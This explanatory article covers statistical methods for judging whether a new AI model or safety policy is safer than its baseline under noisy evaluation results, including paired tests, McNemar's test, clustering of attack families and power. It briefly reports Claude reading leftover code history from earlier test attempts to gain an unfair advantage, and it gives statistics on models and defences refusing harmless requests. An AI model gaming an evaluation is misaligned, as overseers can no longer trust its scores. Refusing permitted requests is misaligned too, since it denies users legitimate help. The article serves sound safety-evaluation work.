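# Judging whether a new model or policy is safer than its baseline when evaluation results are noisy

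## What is being compared, and where the noise comes from

A safety evaluation measures how an AI system behaves on a fixed list of prompts or tasks, called items. A judge (a person, a program or another model) gives a verdict on each response. Developers run an evaluation when they consider replacing the system now in use, the baseline, with a new one, the candidate. The candidate may have a new model or a new policy, meaning the settings around a model that govern its behaviour, such as a system prompt, a filter or the harness that lets it act as an agent.

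The evaluation produces two numbers. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of attack prompts that produce the harmful outcome, so lower is safer. The benign pass rate is the share of harmless requests that the system handles as it should, so higher is better. A candidate should replace the baseline if it lowers the ASR without reducing the benign pass rate by more than the developer will accept. The developer sets this limit, called the non-inferiority margin, before anyone sees the scores.

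Suppose a developer runs both systems once on 200 attack items and 200 benign items, with these counts:

| | Both systems | Baseline only | Candidate only | Neither | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds | 8 | 16 | 6 | 170 | 200 |
| Benign request passes | 179 | 9 | 5 | 7 | 200 |

The baseline fails 24 attack items, an ASR of 12%, and the candidate fails 14, or 7%. The baseline passes 188 benign items (94%) and the candidate passes 184 (92%). A flip is an item on which the two systems receive different verdicts. The attack items include 22 flips, six of them against the candidate, and the benign items include 14. The candidate looks five points safer and two points less useful, but rerunning the same two systems could change both scores, so the raw gaps alone do not establish either difference.

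### Why the decision needs both rates

A system that refuses every request has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero but is useless. Testing only attack prompts can't distinguish it from a system that recognises harm. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports an example from tests that disguise requests in an encoding. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, refused 99% of the encoded harmful requests. This result is equally consistent with the model recognising the harm and with it refusing any encoded request. Distinguishing between these explanations requires testing harmless requests in the same encoding.

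*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compares 21 models and finds almost no correlation between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones (r = −0.032, where zero means no linear relation), though 21 models are too few to exclude a moderate correlation in either direction. Llama-3-8B complied with 0.30% of harmful requests but refused 11.12% of harmless ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26% of harmless requests but complied with 29.71% of harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B scored below 1% on both, so a model can comply with few harmful requests without refusing many harmless ones.

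Adding a defence to an existing model often makes it less helpful. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) finds that highly conservative defences tend to refuse safe prompts, and that the loss of helpfulness depends on both the model and the defence. A filter that caused no such loss on the old model therefore needs to be tested again on safe prompts with the new one.

The choice of benign items also affects the result. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), two defences, Self-Reminder and RPO, kept average refusals below 1% on ordinary science, mathematics and coding questions. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, the same defences raised refusals by 8 and 16 percentage points. A benign set made up of coding questions would not have shown these increases. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives a similar example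 from outside safety. A team that tests only whether an agent searches the web when it should may end up with an agent that searches for almost everything.

### From prompt to verdict

A language model can return different outputs for the same input, although evaluation software is often written as if it always returned the same one. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists sampling, hardware, the environment and the evaluation procedure among the causes. Following a single attack item from start to finish shows where each of these affects the result.

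Someone first has to write or select the items, and another equally reasonable set of 200 prompts would have produced a different score. This variation is item noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from a larger, unseen population and the score as an estimate of the rate over that population. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example in which model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right, model B gets 52, and each gives the same answers every time. The difference still doesn't reliably show that B is better, because the random choice of questions typically shifts such a score by about five questions.

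Whether item noise matters depends on what the developer wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed list of questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Some pairs of models differ significantly on the first but not the second. A developer who cares about attacks that nobody has written yet wants to know the second.

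In safety work, though, the assumption that test items are drawn at random is only partly true. Testers often write attack prompts in families, with many variants of a single trick, and real attackers adapt to the defence they meet. A family of variants carries less information than the same number of unrelated prompts. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test in which many questions share a passage, Miller found that accounting for the shared passages roughly tripled the estimated error.

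The prompt then goes to the system, which writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, normally drawing each token at random from a set of probabilities. A second request with the same prompt gives different wording and sometimes turns a refusal into compliance. This variation is called response noise. At temperature zero the system always picks the most probable next token, which removes the deliberate randomness. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, notes that outputs still vary at this setting through effects such as batching, in which a provider's servers process several requests together. The grouping can change the order of the arithmetic, and because computers round as they go, a different order gives a very slightly different result.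 When two tokens are almost equally probable, that difference can decide which one the system writes, and the rest of the response follows from it.

The response then goes to a judge model, which can label the same response harmful on one call and harmless on the next. This is judge noise, and estimates of its size vary a good deal. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that 44.7% of the variance in a judge's scores was noise within questions, and the rest reflected stable differences between questions. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) found that collecting fresh responses produced 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as rerunning the judges on the old ones. Both findings can be right, because the second paper combined scores from a fixed panel of judges, and combined scores vary less than the single scores measured in the first. Neither figure comes from yes-or-no safety verdicts, so neither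 transfers directly to an ASR.

Agents, which act through tools over many steps, add another source of noise. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) points to tool execution and timing as causes of different outcomes on the same task. Leftover files or cached data can also carry over from one attempt to the next. Anthropic reports that in some internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the code history left by earlier attempts. Attempts that share such traces are not independent, so ten of them provide less information than ten clean ones.

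### Differences in setup

Item, response and judge noise average out over enough independent items, responses and judgements, but a difference in setup does not. If the baseline's score comes from one provider's servers and the candidate's from another's, a thousand repeats (further runs of the same systems on the same items) will give a precise estimate of a difference that mixes the effect of the servers with that of the candidate. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) states formally that random components of error shrink as evaluators aggregate results within one design, while the effects of fixed choices such as temperature or scoring method shrink only when they aggregate across designs.

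*Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* shows how large such an effect can be. Anthropic's engineers ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, with six different allowances of computing resources, keeping the Claude model, harness and tasks the same. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with unlimited resources than with the strictest allowance, which is more than the five points by which the candidate beats the baseline in the example above. Part of the rise came from infrastructure errors falling from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5%, and part from agents trying methods that needed more resources than the strict limits allowed. In an attack test, strict limits would probably make a model look safer than it is, since an agent that crashes halfway rarely completes the harmful task.

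Judges bring steady differences as well as chance ones. Some are simply harsher than others. On the chat benchmark MT-Bench, *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes more than 94% of the benchmark variance, at its default settings, to constant offsets between judges. The International Network's document accordingly asks evaluators to keep scoring criteria, rubrics and graders the same across the systems they compare. (It covers mainly capability tests and leaves red-team testing outside its scope, but the reasoning carries over.)

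Using one judge for both systems removes the offset between judges, but that judge can still be wrong. The binary jailbreak judge in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* wrongly flagged a successful attack on 61% to 70% of plain harmless prompts. In effect, it was detecting any response that wasn't a refusal. Such a judge scores a candidate that answers a dangerous question with harmless general advice worse than one that declines outright, and repeating the run does not correct this.

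### Putting a size on chance

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For a rate p measured once on each of n independent items, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). The baseline's ASR of 12% on 200 items has a standard error of √(0.12 × 0.88/200), or 2.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which here gives about 7.5% to 16.5%. The 95% means that if many developers each drew their own 200 items and built an interval this way, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true rate.

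The p-value of a comparison between two systems is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the systems were actually equal. It is not the probability that they are equal. By convention, researchers call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. An evaluation with 40% power to detect a five-point improvement will miss an improvement of that size 60% of the time, so a non-significant result from it is weak evidence that nothing changed.

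The standard error already includes response noise and judge noise, as long as they affect each item independently. It does not include problems that affect a whole run, such as a slow server or a full disk. Anthropic's engineers report anecdotally that pass rates fluctuate with the time of day, but they have not measured this.

Repeats reduce only part of the error. Miller splits the variance of a score (the square of its standard error) into an item part and a response part. With K runs on each of n items,

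variance of the score = (item variance + response variance / K) / n.

In Miller's worked example, the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items. Running each item twice instead of once cuts the total variance by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds, so any further reduction requires more items.

Repeat runs reduce the standard error only to the extent that the same attack succeeds on some attempts and fails on others, which a single run cannot show. The baseline's 12% could mean that 12% of attacks work every time and the rest never do. Every rerun would then return the same verdicts, and the standard error would still be 2.3 points after ten runs. If every attack instead had a 12% chance on each attempt, ten runs would bring the standard error down to about 0.7 points. Wang found that response noise usually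 exceeds item noise when an evaluator compares two models' results on each question (a paired comparison), which favours repeats. His data come entirely from tests of correctness, and attack prompts may behave differently.

### Mean, any-of-k and all-of-k

A developer who has run each item k times must also decide how to combine the verdicts. The mean is the share of all attempts that succeed. The any-of-k rate, called pass@k in coding benchmarks, is the share of items on which at least one attempt succeeds. The all-of-k rate, called pass^k, is the share of items on which every attempt succeeds. Because these rates measure different things, collecting more data will not make them converge.

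If an attack succeeds 30% of the time on each attempt and the attacker gets ten independent attempts, the mean success rate is 30%. The chance that all ten fail is 0.7^10, or about 2.8%, so the chance that at least one succeeds (the any-of-10 rate) is about 97%. The chance that all ten succeed is about six in a million. One developer could truthfully report this system's ASR as 30% and another as 97%.

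The any-of-k rate better reflects the risk from an attacker who can retry freely, because the attacker needs only one success. For benign requests, the all-of-k rate matters more, because people expect a harmless request to work every time. Anthropic's guide gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts, which would succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

The mean does not determine the other two rates. If 12% of attacks always work and the rest never do, the any-of-10 rate is also 12%. If every attack has a 12% chance of working on each attempt, the any-of-10 rate is 72%. The choice of rate can also reverse a ranking. A system with a 7% chance of failure per attempt on every item has a lower mean than a system that always fails on the same 12% of items and never on the rest, but its any-of-10 rate is 52%, compared with 12% for the other system.

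The counts in the example show that neither system fails on items purely at random. If the baseline's 24 failures had fallen at random, fewer than two would be expected to coincide with the candidate's 14, but eight did. Some attack prompts are evidently harder than others for both systems to resist. With one run per item, though, the developer knows only each system's average failure rate, and cannot say how either would hold up against an attacker who tries ten times.

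## Statistical theory: testing a difference on the same items

In the example, 24 of 200 attacks succeed against the baseline and 14 against the candidate, a drop of five percentage points. How surprising that drop would be if the systems were equally safe depends on the standard error of the difference between the two scores. A developer who kept the verdict on each item, rather than only the totals, can calculate a standard error about a fifth smaller.

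### The standard error of a difference

If two estimates are independent, the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances, because an error in either estimate moves the difference. For two systems tested on separate sets of items, Miller therefore gives

standard error of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²),

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two scores. The baseline's is 2.3 points and the candidate's, √(0.07 × 0.93/200), is 1.8 points, which makes 2.9 points for the difference. The five-point drop is 1.71 times as large. If the systems were equal, chance would produce a gap of at least that size, in one direction or the other, about 9% of the time, so the drop misses the conventional 5% threshold.

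This calculation would be right if each system had faced its own 200 attacks. Both faced the same 200, though, and a draw that happens to contain many hard-to-resist prompts raises both scores together. Subtracting one score from the other cancels that shared error. The full formula accounts for this with the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together:

variance of the difference = (baseline variance + candidate variance − 2 × covariance) / n.

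For yes-or-no verdicts, the covariance is the share of items on which both systems fail, minus the share expected if their failures were unrelated. Both fail on 8 of the 200 attacks, or 4%. If their failures were unrelated, both would be expected to fail on 0.12 × 0.07, or 0.84%. The covariance is therefore 0.0316, and the variance of the difference is (0.1056 + 0.0651 − 0.0632)/200. The standard error is the square root of that variance, or 2.3 percentage points.

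A shorter way to compute the standard error is to score each item +1 if the attack succeeds only against the baseline, −1 if it succeeds only against the candidate, and 0 if the verdicts agree. The mean score is (16 − 6)/200, or five points, and the variance is (16 + 6)/200 − 0.05², or 0.1075. Dividing the variance by 200 and taking the square root gives the same standard error, 2.3 points. The drop is now 2.16 standard errors from zero, with a two-sided p-value of about 0.03 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 to 9.5 points.

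Pairing helps more when the two systems' verdicts are more strongly correlated. In the example, the correlation is 0.38. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models on popular benchmarks. The gain can be much larger when the candidate is a lightly modified version of the baseline. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) considers a compressed copy of a model that scores about 50% and disagrees with the original on about 10% of items. Ignoring the pairing in that case would overstate the standard error by a factor of about 2.2.

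Readers of a published comparison rarely have the item-level verdicts. Miller asks evaluators to report the correlation as well as the scores, so that readers can calculate the paired standard error as √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × SE₁ × SE₂ × correlation).

Pairing removes only the error that the systems share, which comes from differences in difficulty between items. Response noise does not cancel, because the randomness in one system's responses is independent of the randomness in the other's.

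### McNemar's test

In 1947 the statistician Quinn McNemar pointed out that only the flips, the items on which two systems differ, matter in deciding which of two paired proportions is larger. The 178 attacks on which the baseline and the candidate agree don't help show which is safer. If the two systems had the same true ASR, each of the 22 flips would be equally likely to go either way. The exact version of McNemar's test calculates how likely 22 fair coin tosses would be to split at least as unevenly as the flips did.

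Six of the 22 flips went against the candidate. Twenty-two tosses of a fair coin have 2²², or 4,194,304, equally likely sequences, and 110,056 of those contain six heads or fewer. The one-sided p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the candidate, is therefore 0.026. A two-sided test also counts results equally lopsided in the other direction, which doubles the p-value to 0.052.

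One mistaken verdict from the judge can change whether the p-value falls below 0.05. If the judge had ruled that one of the six attacks that succeeded only against the candidate had failed, the split would have been 16 to 5 and the two-sided p-value 0.027. If it had instead marked one more attack as successful against the candidate alone, the split would have been 16 to 7 and the p-value 0.093.

The test depends on how evenly the flips split between the two directions, so it can return a p-value of 1 even when there are many flips. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports a small retest in which Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed items on the first run and 8 on the second, but gave the same verdict on only 11. The seven flips must have split four to three, the most even split possible. A developer who looked only at the number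 of flips would have concluded that something had changed.

Kübler and colleagues use the one-sided exact test to check whether a model has become worse after engineers compress it or move it to different software. They also show that when the systems are equal, the variance of the difference simplifies to the flip rate divided by the number of items. For 22 flips in 200 items, the standard error is √(0.11/200), again about 2.3 points.

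### Why the answers differ, and when to choose the test

The same 200 pairs of verdicts have now produced p-values on both sides of 0.05. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) analyses a medical data set that happens to have the same number of flips in each direction. Of 161 patients with myeloma, a blood cancer, 16 gained a complete response after further treatment and 6 lost one. The paper's p-values for several versions of the test also apply to the attack data, because they depend only on the flips.

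| Method | p-value for the five-point drop |
|---|---|
| Unpaired difference, two-sided | 0.087 |
| Paired difference, two-sided | 0.031 |
| McNemar, normal approximation, two-sided | 0.033 |
| McNemar, normal approximation with continuity correction, two-sided | 0.055 |
| McNemar, exact, two-sided | 0.052 |
| McNemar, mid-p, two-sided | 0.035 |
| McNemar, exact, one-sided | 0.026 |

The unpaired figure is the highest, and the only entry that is wrong for this design, because it counts differences in item difficulty as noise even though both systems faced the same items. The paired difference and the plain McNemar approximation differ slightly because the first estimates the variance from the observed gap and the second assumes there is no gap.

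The exact two-sided figure is higher than either approximation because flips come in whole numbers. With 22 flips, the least lopsided split with a p-value below 0.05 is 17 to 5, so a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of only 1.7%. The continuity correction adjusts the normal approximation to match the exact test more closely, which makes it similarly conservative. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed split, which makes the test much less conservative but no longer guarantees a false-alarm rate below 5%.

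Statisticians disagree about which version to use. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) follows a common convention, using the exact test below 25 flips and the continuity-corrected test at 25 or more. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p version and advise against ever using the other two, which were far too conservative in their enumerations. A developer claiming that a new system is safer can still reasonably choose the exact test, accepting its lower power in exchange for a guaranteed limit on false alarms. It is harder to defend switching between the exact and mid-p tests after seeing that one gives a p-value of 0.052 and the other 0.035.

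A developer who runs several tests and reports the most favourable has a false-alarm rate above the stated 5%, because only one of them has to come out significant by chance. Choosing the direction of a one-sided test to match the observed difference doubles the false-alarm rate, because a false alarm can then come from either tail.

Kübler and colleagues defend the one-sided test because they only want to detect deterioration. A developer who wants evidence of improvement before replacing the baseline can make a similar argument. But a one-sided test for improvement cannot establish that the candidate is worse, however bad its score, so someone who would want to report that result should plan a two-sided test from the start. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* is a good example of planning tests in advance. It fixed the planned comparisons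 in writing before the main runs and labelled everything added afterwards as exploratory.

The difference between 0.026 and 0.052 is not meaningful in itself, because both p-values describe the same 16 flips against 6, which is moderate evidence that the candidate resists these attacks better. Choosing a one-sided or two-sided test in advance matters because it fixes what the 5% threshold means.

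### Overlapping confidence intervals

Two systems can differ significantly on the same items even when their error bars overlap. The baseline's 95% interval runs from 7.5% to 16.5% and the candidate's from 3.5% to 10.5%, an overlap of three points, but the paired analysis gives a p-value of 0.03. People often compare systems by checking whether the error bars overlap, and many readers would conclude that these two are tied.

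The overlap rule is too strict because it adds the two standard errors directly. For the intervals to separate, the gap must exceed 1.96 × (SE₁ + SE₂), which is 8.0 points here. An unpaired test needs 1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²), or 5.7 points, since two independent errors are unlikely to be both large and in opposite directions. The paired analysis needs only 4.5 points. *Inference by eye* (Cumming, 2008) gives a rule of thumb for independent means. Intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.01, and they can overlap by about half the length of one arm before the p-value reaches 0.05. The rule doesn't apply to paired data, because the separate intervals contain no information about the covariance.

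Even a correct test that finds no significant difference would not show that the systems are equal. The unpaired interval for the drop in attack success runs from −0.7 to 10.7 points. It includes zero, but also a ten-point drop, which would be most of the baseline's ASR. It is better to publish the interval for the difference, because readers can see from it which differences the data exclude.

### Attacks that come in families

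All of the calculations so far treat the 200 attacks as separate draws. If testers wrote them as variants of a few tricks, the flips are not separate coin tosses either. Miller's remedy is to add up the item differences within each family before squaring them. With dᵢ for the difference on item i and d̄ for the average difference,

clustered standard error = (1/n) × √(sum over families of [sum within the family of (dᵢ − d̄)]²).

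This standard error is close to the ordinary one if the variants in a family flip independently of each other, but larger if they flip together, because their deviations add up before squaring.

Suppose the 200 attacks form 25 families, each with eight variants of one trick. The 16 flips in the candidate's favour make up two whole families, and the six flips against it are all in a third. The ordinary paired standard error is still 2.3 points, but the clustered standard error is 6.3 points, and the p-value rises from 0.03 to about 0.43. The candidate blocks two tricks that worked on the baseline but fails against most variants of one that did not. That is very little evidence that the candidate is safer, however many variants of each trick the testers wrote.

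For single scores, Miller found that the correction multiplied the standard error by 1.88 on MGSM, a set of mathematics questions each repeated in several languages, but by only 1.10 on RACE-H, a reading-comprehension test. Pairing may reduce the problem a little by cancelling out the difficulty that items in a family share. With attack prompts, pairing seems at least as likely to increase it, because a filter trained to recognise one trick will tend to block most of its variants at once.

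Anthropic advises defining the families by whatever the evaluators drew at random. If they picked 25 jailbreak techniques and generated eight prompts from each, each technique is a family. The exact McNemar test does not correct for similarity within families, so the p-values of 0.026 and 0.052 hold only if the attacks are unrelated.

### What repeats add to a comparison

With one run per system, the developer cannot tell how many of the 22 flips would happen again. Suppose each attempt at an attack succeeds with probability a against the baseline and b against the candidate. The response noise on that item is a(1 − a) + b(1 − b), which is zero if each system gives the same result on every attempt and largest when both probabilities are one half. The item noise is the variation of a − b across items. If the candidate lowered the chance of success by the same amount on every attack, the difference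 would have no item noise, however much the attacks varied in difficulty.

With K runs on each of N items, the formula for a single score carries over to the difference:

variance of the difference = (item part + response part / K) / N.

The 11% flip rate in the example puts the total of item noise and response noise at about 0.11, but doesn't determine how much comes from each. If item noise is 0.03 and response noise is 0.08, the formula gives the values below for 200 items. The last column is the true drop that a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time.

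| Runs per item | Standard error of the difference | Drop detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 points | 5.8 points |
| 2 | 1.9 points | 4.7 points |
| 5 | 1.5 points | 3.8 points |
| 10 | 1.4 points | 3.4 points |
| No limit | 1.2 points | 3.0 points |

The first five runs provide most of the reduction in standard error, and no number of runs brings it below 1.2 points. With 1,000 responses per system, one run on each of 1,000 unrelated attacks would give a standard error of about 1.0 point, compared with 1.5 for five runs on each of 200 attacks. Repeated runs are therefore mainly useful when good attack prompts are scarce or expensive to write, as they often are in safety testing.

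An average score doesn't show how much of the noise comes from variation between runs and how much from variation between questions. In a NIST example, language models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one about tables of data and one about formal fallacies. On the table task, their answers to each question were more consistent from run to run, but their performance varied more between questions. Repeating each question would therefore help more on the fallacies task.

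Some evaluations don't need repeats. When a multiple-choice test takes its answer from a model's first token, Miller suggests scoring the probability of the correct token, which removes response noise. He warns against lowering the temperature to reduce this noise. Attack tests can rarely use token probabilities, because the judge needs a full response to decide whether it is harmful.

### Why repeats are not new items

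When each system is run five times on 200 attacks, the correct procedure is to average the runs for each attack, take the difference between the two systems' averages, and compute the standard error from the 200 differences. Miller points out that several answers to the same question are not independent draws, so they form a family like any other. Treating the 1,000 verdicts per system as separate items therefore understates the standard error. With a flip rate of 11%, it gives √(0.11/1000), or 1.0 point, when the correct figure under the assumed split is 1.5. The gap widens with more runs, and at 100 runs the pooled calculation gives 0.2 points, although the true standard error is still above 1.2.

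These averages are usually fractions. The exact McNemar test doesn't work with fractions, but the paired standard error can be calculated from them without any change. Kübler and colleagues also offer a permutation test for scores that are not simply right or wrong. In a paired permutation test, a program randomly swaps the two systems' scores within items many times and counts how often the shuffled scores differ by at least as much as the real ones.

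Wang objects to using the spread of overall scores from five full runs of an evaluation as the margin of error. One reason is that all five runs use the same items, so their spread contains no item noise. He criticises the confidence intervals published with Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, for this reason.

The other fault is that five numbers are too few to estimate a spread reliably. Wang simulates five runs on 100 items, with every verdict a fair coin toss, so that the true standard error from response noise is five points. He estimates its square, the variance, first from the five overall scores and then by averaging the variance within each item across the 100 items. Both methods are right on average, but the variance of the first estimate is about 500 times that of the second. The five overall scores would typically give a standard error between 1.7 and 8.3 points, while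 the item-level method would give one between about 4.8 and 5.2.

The item-level method assumes that chance affects each item independently. A slow server that affects an entire run breaks that assumption, and the resulting error would appear only in the differences between whole runs. The run averages are therefore worth checking for such problems, even though they are a poor basis for a margin of error.

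An estimate of the item part from a few runs, made for planning purposes, will be too high unless it is corrected for the remaining response noise. With five runs, the variance of the averaged differences in the example would be about 0.046, because it still includes a fifth of the response noise (0.016). This variance is correct for calculating the standard error of the current evaluation, but it is about 50% higher than the true item part of 0.03. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, Wang found that skipping the correction left a typical error of 70% in the estimated item variance, even with 2,000 resampled questions. Adding questions does not remove this error, because each one carries the same bias.

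### Wang's measurements

Whether repeats are worthwhile depends on the relative size of the response noise and the item noise, and Wang has by far the largest set of measurements. He collected question-level results for many models on many benchmarks and compared every pair of models on the same questions, more than 100,000 pairs in all. Where models had answered each question several times, he could separate the two kinds of noise. On MATH500 he had about 1,000 answers per question from each model.

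He concludes from these comparisons that response noise usually exceeds item noise. On MATH500, the item part of the standard error was typically less than half the response part. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, it was about a sixth of the response part when he compared two training runs that started from the same model. Averaging 36 answers per question would shrink the total standard error in that comparison to about a quarter of its original size.

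Models trained on similar data with similar methods tend to do badly on the same questions, so pairing cancels most of the item noise in the difference. Response noise remains and becomes the larger part of the total. Pairing and repeats together therefore reduce noise more than either does alone. Wang's figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, show this for typical pairs of models that solve about half of the problems.

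| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Gap needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Wang also offers a shortcut for reading other people's results. With one answer per question, the paired standard error of a difference is usually close to the ordinary standard error of one model's score. In the example, both happen to be 2.3 points. The shortcut is less reliable for models that score near chance on multiple-choice tests, where the noise is closer to what two independent guessers would produce.

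The relative size of response noise and item noise depends on the settings. On CRUXEval, a test of understanding code, response noise made up most of the total noise at a temperature of 0.8 and item noise made up most of it at 0.2, while the total hardly changed. A developer who tests at a low temperature may therefore gain less from repeating each item than Wang's main finding suggests.

Attack tests could differ from the correctness tests he measured. If a well-defended system refuses most attacks every time and a few prompts nearly always get through, averaging repeated responses removes very little noise. He also did not correct for families of related questions, which matter more in attack sets than in most mathematics tests. His formulas apply unchanged to safety data, but a developer would need to measure the two parts on a pilot set before relying on his finding about their relative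 size.

Wang warns that, with enough runs, the difference between a model that answers each question correctly 61% of the time and one that does so 60% of the time becomes statistically significant. Repeated runs can make a difference of any size detectable, so the developer has to decide separately how large a difference is worth acting on.

### How many items a comparison needs

Kübler and colleagues give a formula for the power of a one-sided paired test. If f is the flip rate, N the number of items and δ the true difference,

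power = 1 − Φ(1.645 − δ × √(N / f)).

Φ is the share of a normal distribution below a given value, and 1.645 is the cut-off for a one-sided test at the 5% level. The formula uses the normal approximation, and the exact test will usually have somewhat less power.

With 200 items and the 11% flip rate from the example, the test has about 69% power to detect a true drop of five points, but only 21% power to detect a drop of two points. Four out of five such evaluations would therefore miss a two-point improvement, which is a sixth of the baseline's 12% ASR. Those that detected it would overestimate it, because with a standard error of 2.3 points, the observed drop must reach about 3.9 points to be significant, nearly twice the true drop.

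Solving the formula for N gives the number of items needed for 80% power:

N = (1.645 + 0.842)² × f / δ².

For the two-point drop, this is about 1,700 items. A two-sided test replaces 1.645 with 1.96 and needs about 2,160 items. Because δ is squared, halving the difference the developer wants to detect quadruples the number of items needed.

Before the evaluation, the flip rate is a guess. For a fixed difference, a higher flip rate means lower power, because more of the disagreement between the systems is noise. Even the 11% in the example is uncertain, since 22 flips in 200 items are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 15%. Across that range, the required sample size goes from roughly 1,000 to 2,400 items.

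Miller's version of the formula accounts for repeats by replacing f with (item part + response part / K), and it uses the two-sided cut-off. In his worked example with 198 questions and fairly noisy models, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest difference detectable with 80% power from 13.2 points to 7.5. In another example, with no response noise, detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions. He suggests about 1,000 as a reasonable minimum for a new benchmark, but few attack sets contain that many unrelated prompts. With the split assumed earlier, five runs per item would lower the one-sided requirement for a two-point drop from 1,700 items to about 710, though the total responses per system would double to more than 3,500.

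Another way to reduce the work is to drop items that are unlikely to flip, as Kübler and colleagues suggest. Items on which both systems agree add nothing to the test. Keeping only the 22 flips would raise the difference from five points to 45, but the noise would grow in proportion, so the signal-to-noise ratio would stay the same. It is hard to know in advance which items will flip, so they run the original model several times with some randomness and discard the items whose verdict never changes. This makes sense for compressed copies of one model, which tend to fail where the original was already unsure. It is riskier with a new model or safety policy, because the candidate may have become vulnerable to an attack that the baseline resists every time, and a developer who had dropped that attack would miss the change.

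## Statistical theory: ties, tolerances and showing that nothing got worse

A decision rule treats two scores as tied when they differ by less than a set tolerance. Developers use tolerances for three purposes: to decide whether two systems tied on a single item, to decide whether their average scores tied, and to set the largest loss they would accept. The first two tolerances allow for noise, so developers can calculate them from data, but the largest acceptable loss is a judgement about harm and usefulness. A tolerance of two points that suits one purpose will usually be wrong for another.

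### Ties on a single item

With one run per system, two systems tie on an item if they receive the same verdict. Repeated runs make ties harder to define. Suppose an attack has a 30% chance of success per attempt against both systems, and the developer makes five attempts on each. The two success counts will differ 73% of the time, and by three or more about 8% of the time, even though the systems are equally vulnerable to this attack.

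A developer can reasonably ignore gaps of one or two attempts when choosing which responses a person should read, but doing so before averaging can hide a real change. Suppose the candidate lowers the chance of success on every attack from 30% to 20%. More than nine items in ten would still count as ties, even though the attack success rate has fallen by ten percentage points. The paired standard error uses the unrounded differences, so the main comparison doesn't need item-level ties.

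### What a fixed tolerance does to two averages

Suppose the developer adopts any candidate whose ASR is more than two points below the baseline's. In the running example, where the standard error of the difference is 2.3 points, a candidate no better than the baseline would pass this rule about 20% of the time. Reducing that rate to 5% requires a tolerance of 1.645 standard errors, or about 3.9 points. A tolerance calculated this way is the one-sided paired test expressed in points, so it has the same low power to detect small improvements.

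Two points on 200 items is exactly four items, so the rule also has to specify whether a gap of exactly two points is enough. With 22 flips, a candidate equal to the baseline passes 26% of the time if it is, and 14% of the time if the gap must be larger.

The tolerance that limits false alarms to 5% is 1.645 × √(f/N), where f is the flip rate and N is the number of items. This tolerance varies a great deal between evaluations.

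| Evaluation | Chance that an equal candidate clears 2 points | Tolerance that holds this chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items, 11% flips | 33% | 7.7 points |
| 200 items, 11% flips | 20% | 3.9 points |
| 200 items, 2% flips | 2% | 1.6 points |
| 1,000 items, 11% flips | 3% | 1.7 points |
| 10,000 items, 11% flips | below 0.1% | 0.5 points |

On the 50-item test, chance alone produces a difference larger than a two-point tolerance a third of the time. On the 10,000-item test, the same tolerance counts a one-point difference as a tie, although that difference is three standard errors from zero. Kübler and colleagues conclude that no fixed accuracy threshold can be robust across models and datasets, and in one of their cases a 2% rule missed a statistically significant loss of 0.79 points. The make-up of the test set also matters, since adding 200 attacks that both systems always resist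 would halve the drop in the example to 2.5 points without changing the evidence for it.

### A loss that is not significant can still be too large

On the benign side of the example, the candidate loses two points, with nine of the 14 flips going against it. The exact one-sided McNemar test gives a p-value of 3,473/16,384, or 0.21. The loss is therefore not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the candidate is as useful as the baseline.

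Researchers often make the mistake of concluding that an effect is absent because a test failed to detect it (Lakens, 2017, *Equivalence Tests*). Here the observed loss is 2 points, with a standard error of √((0.07 − 0.02²)/200), or 1.87 points, so the one-sided 95% upper bound is 2 + 1.645 × 1.87, or 5.1 points. Since the baseline fails 6% of harmless requests, the data are compatible with a candidate that fails about 11%.

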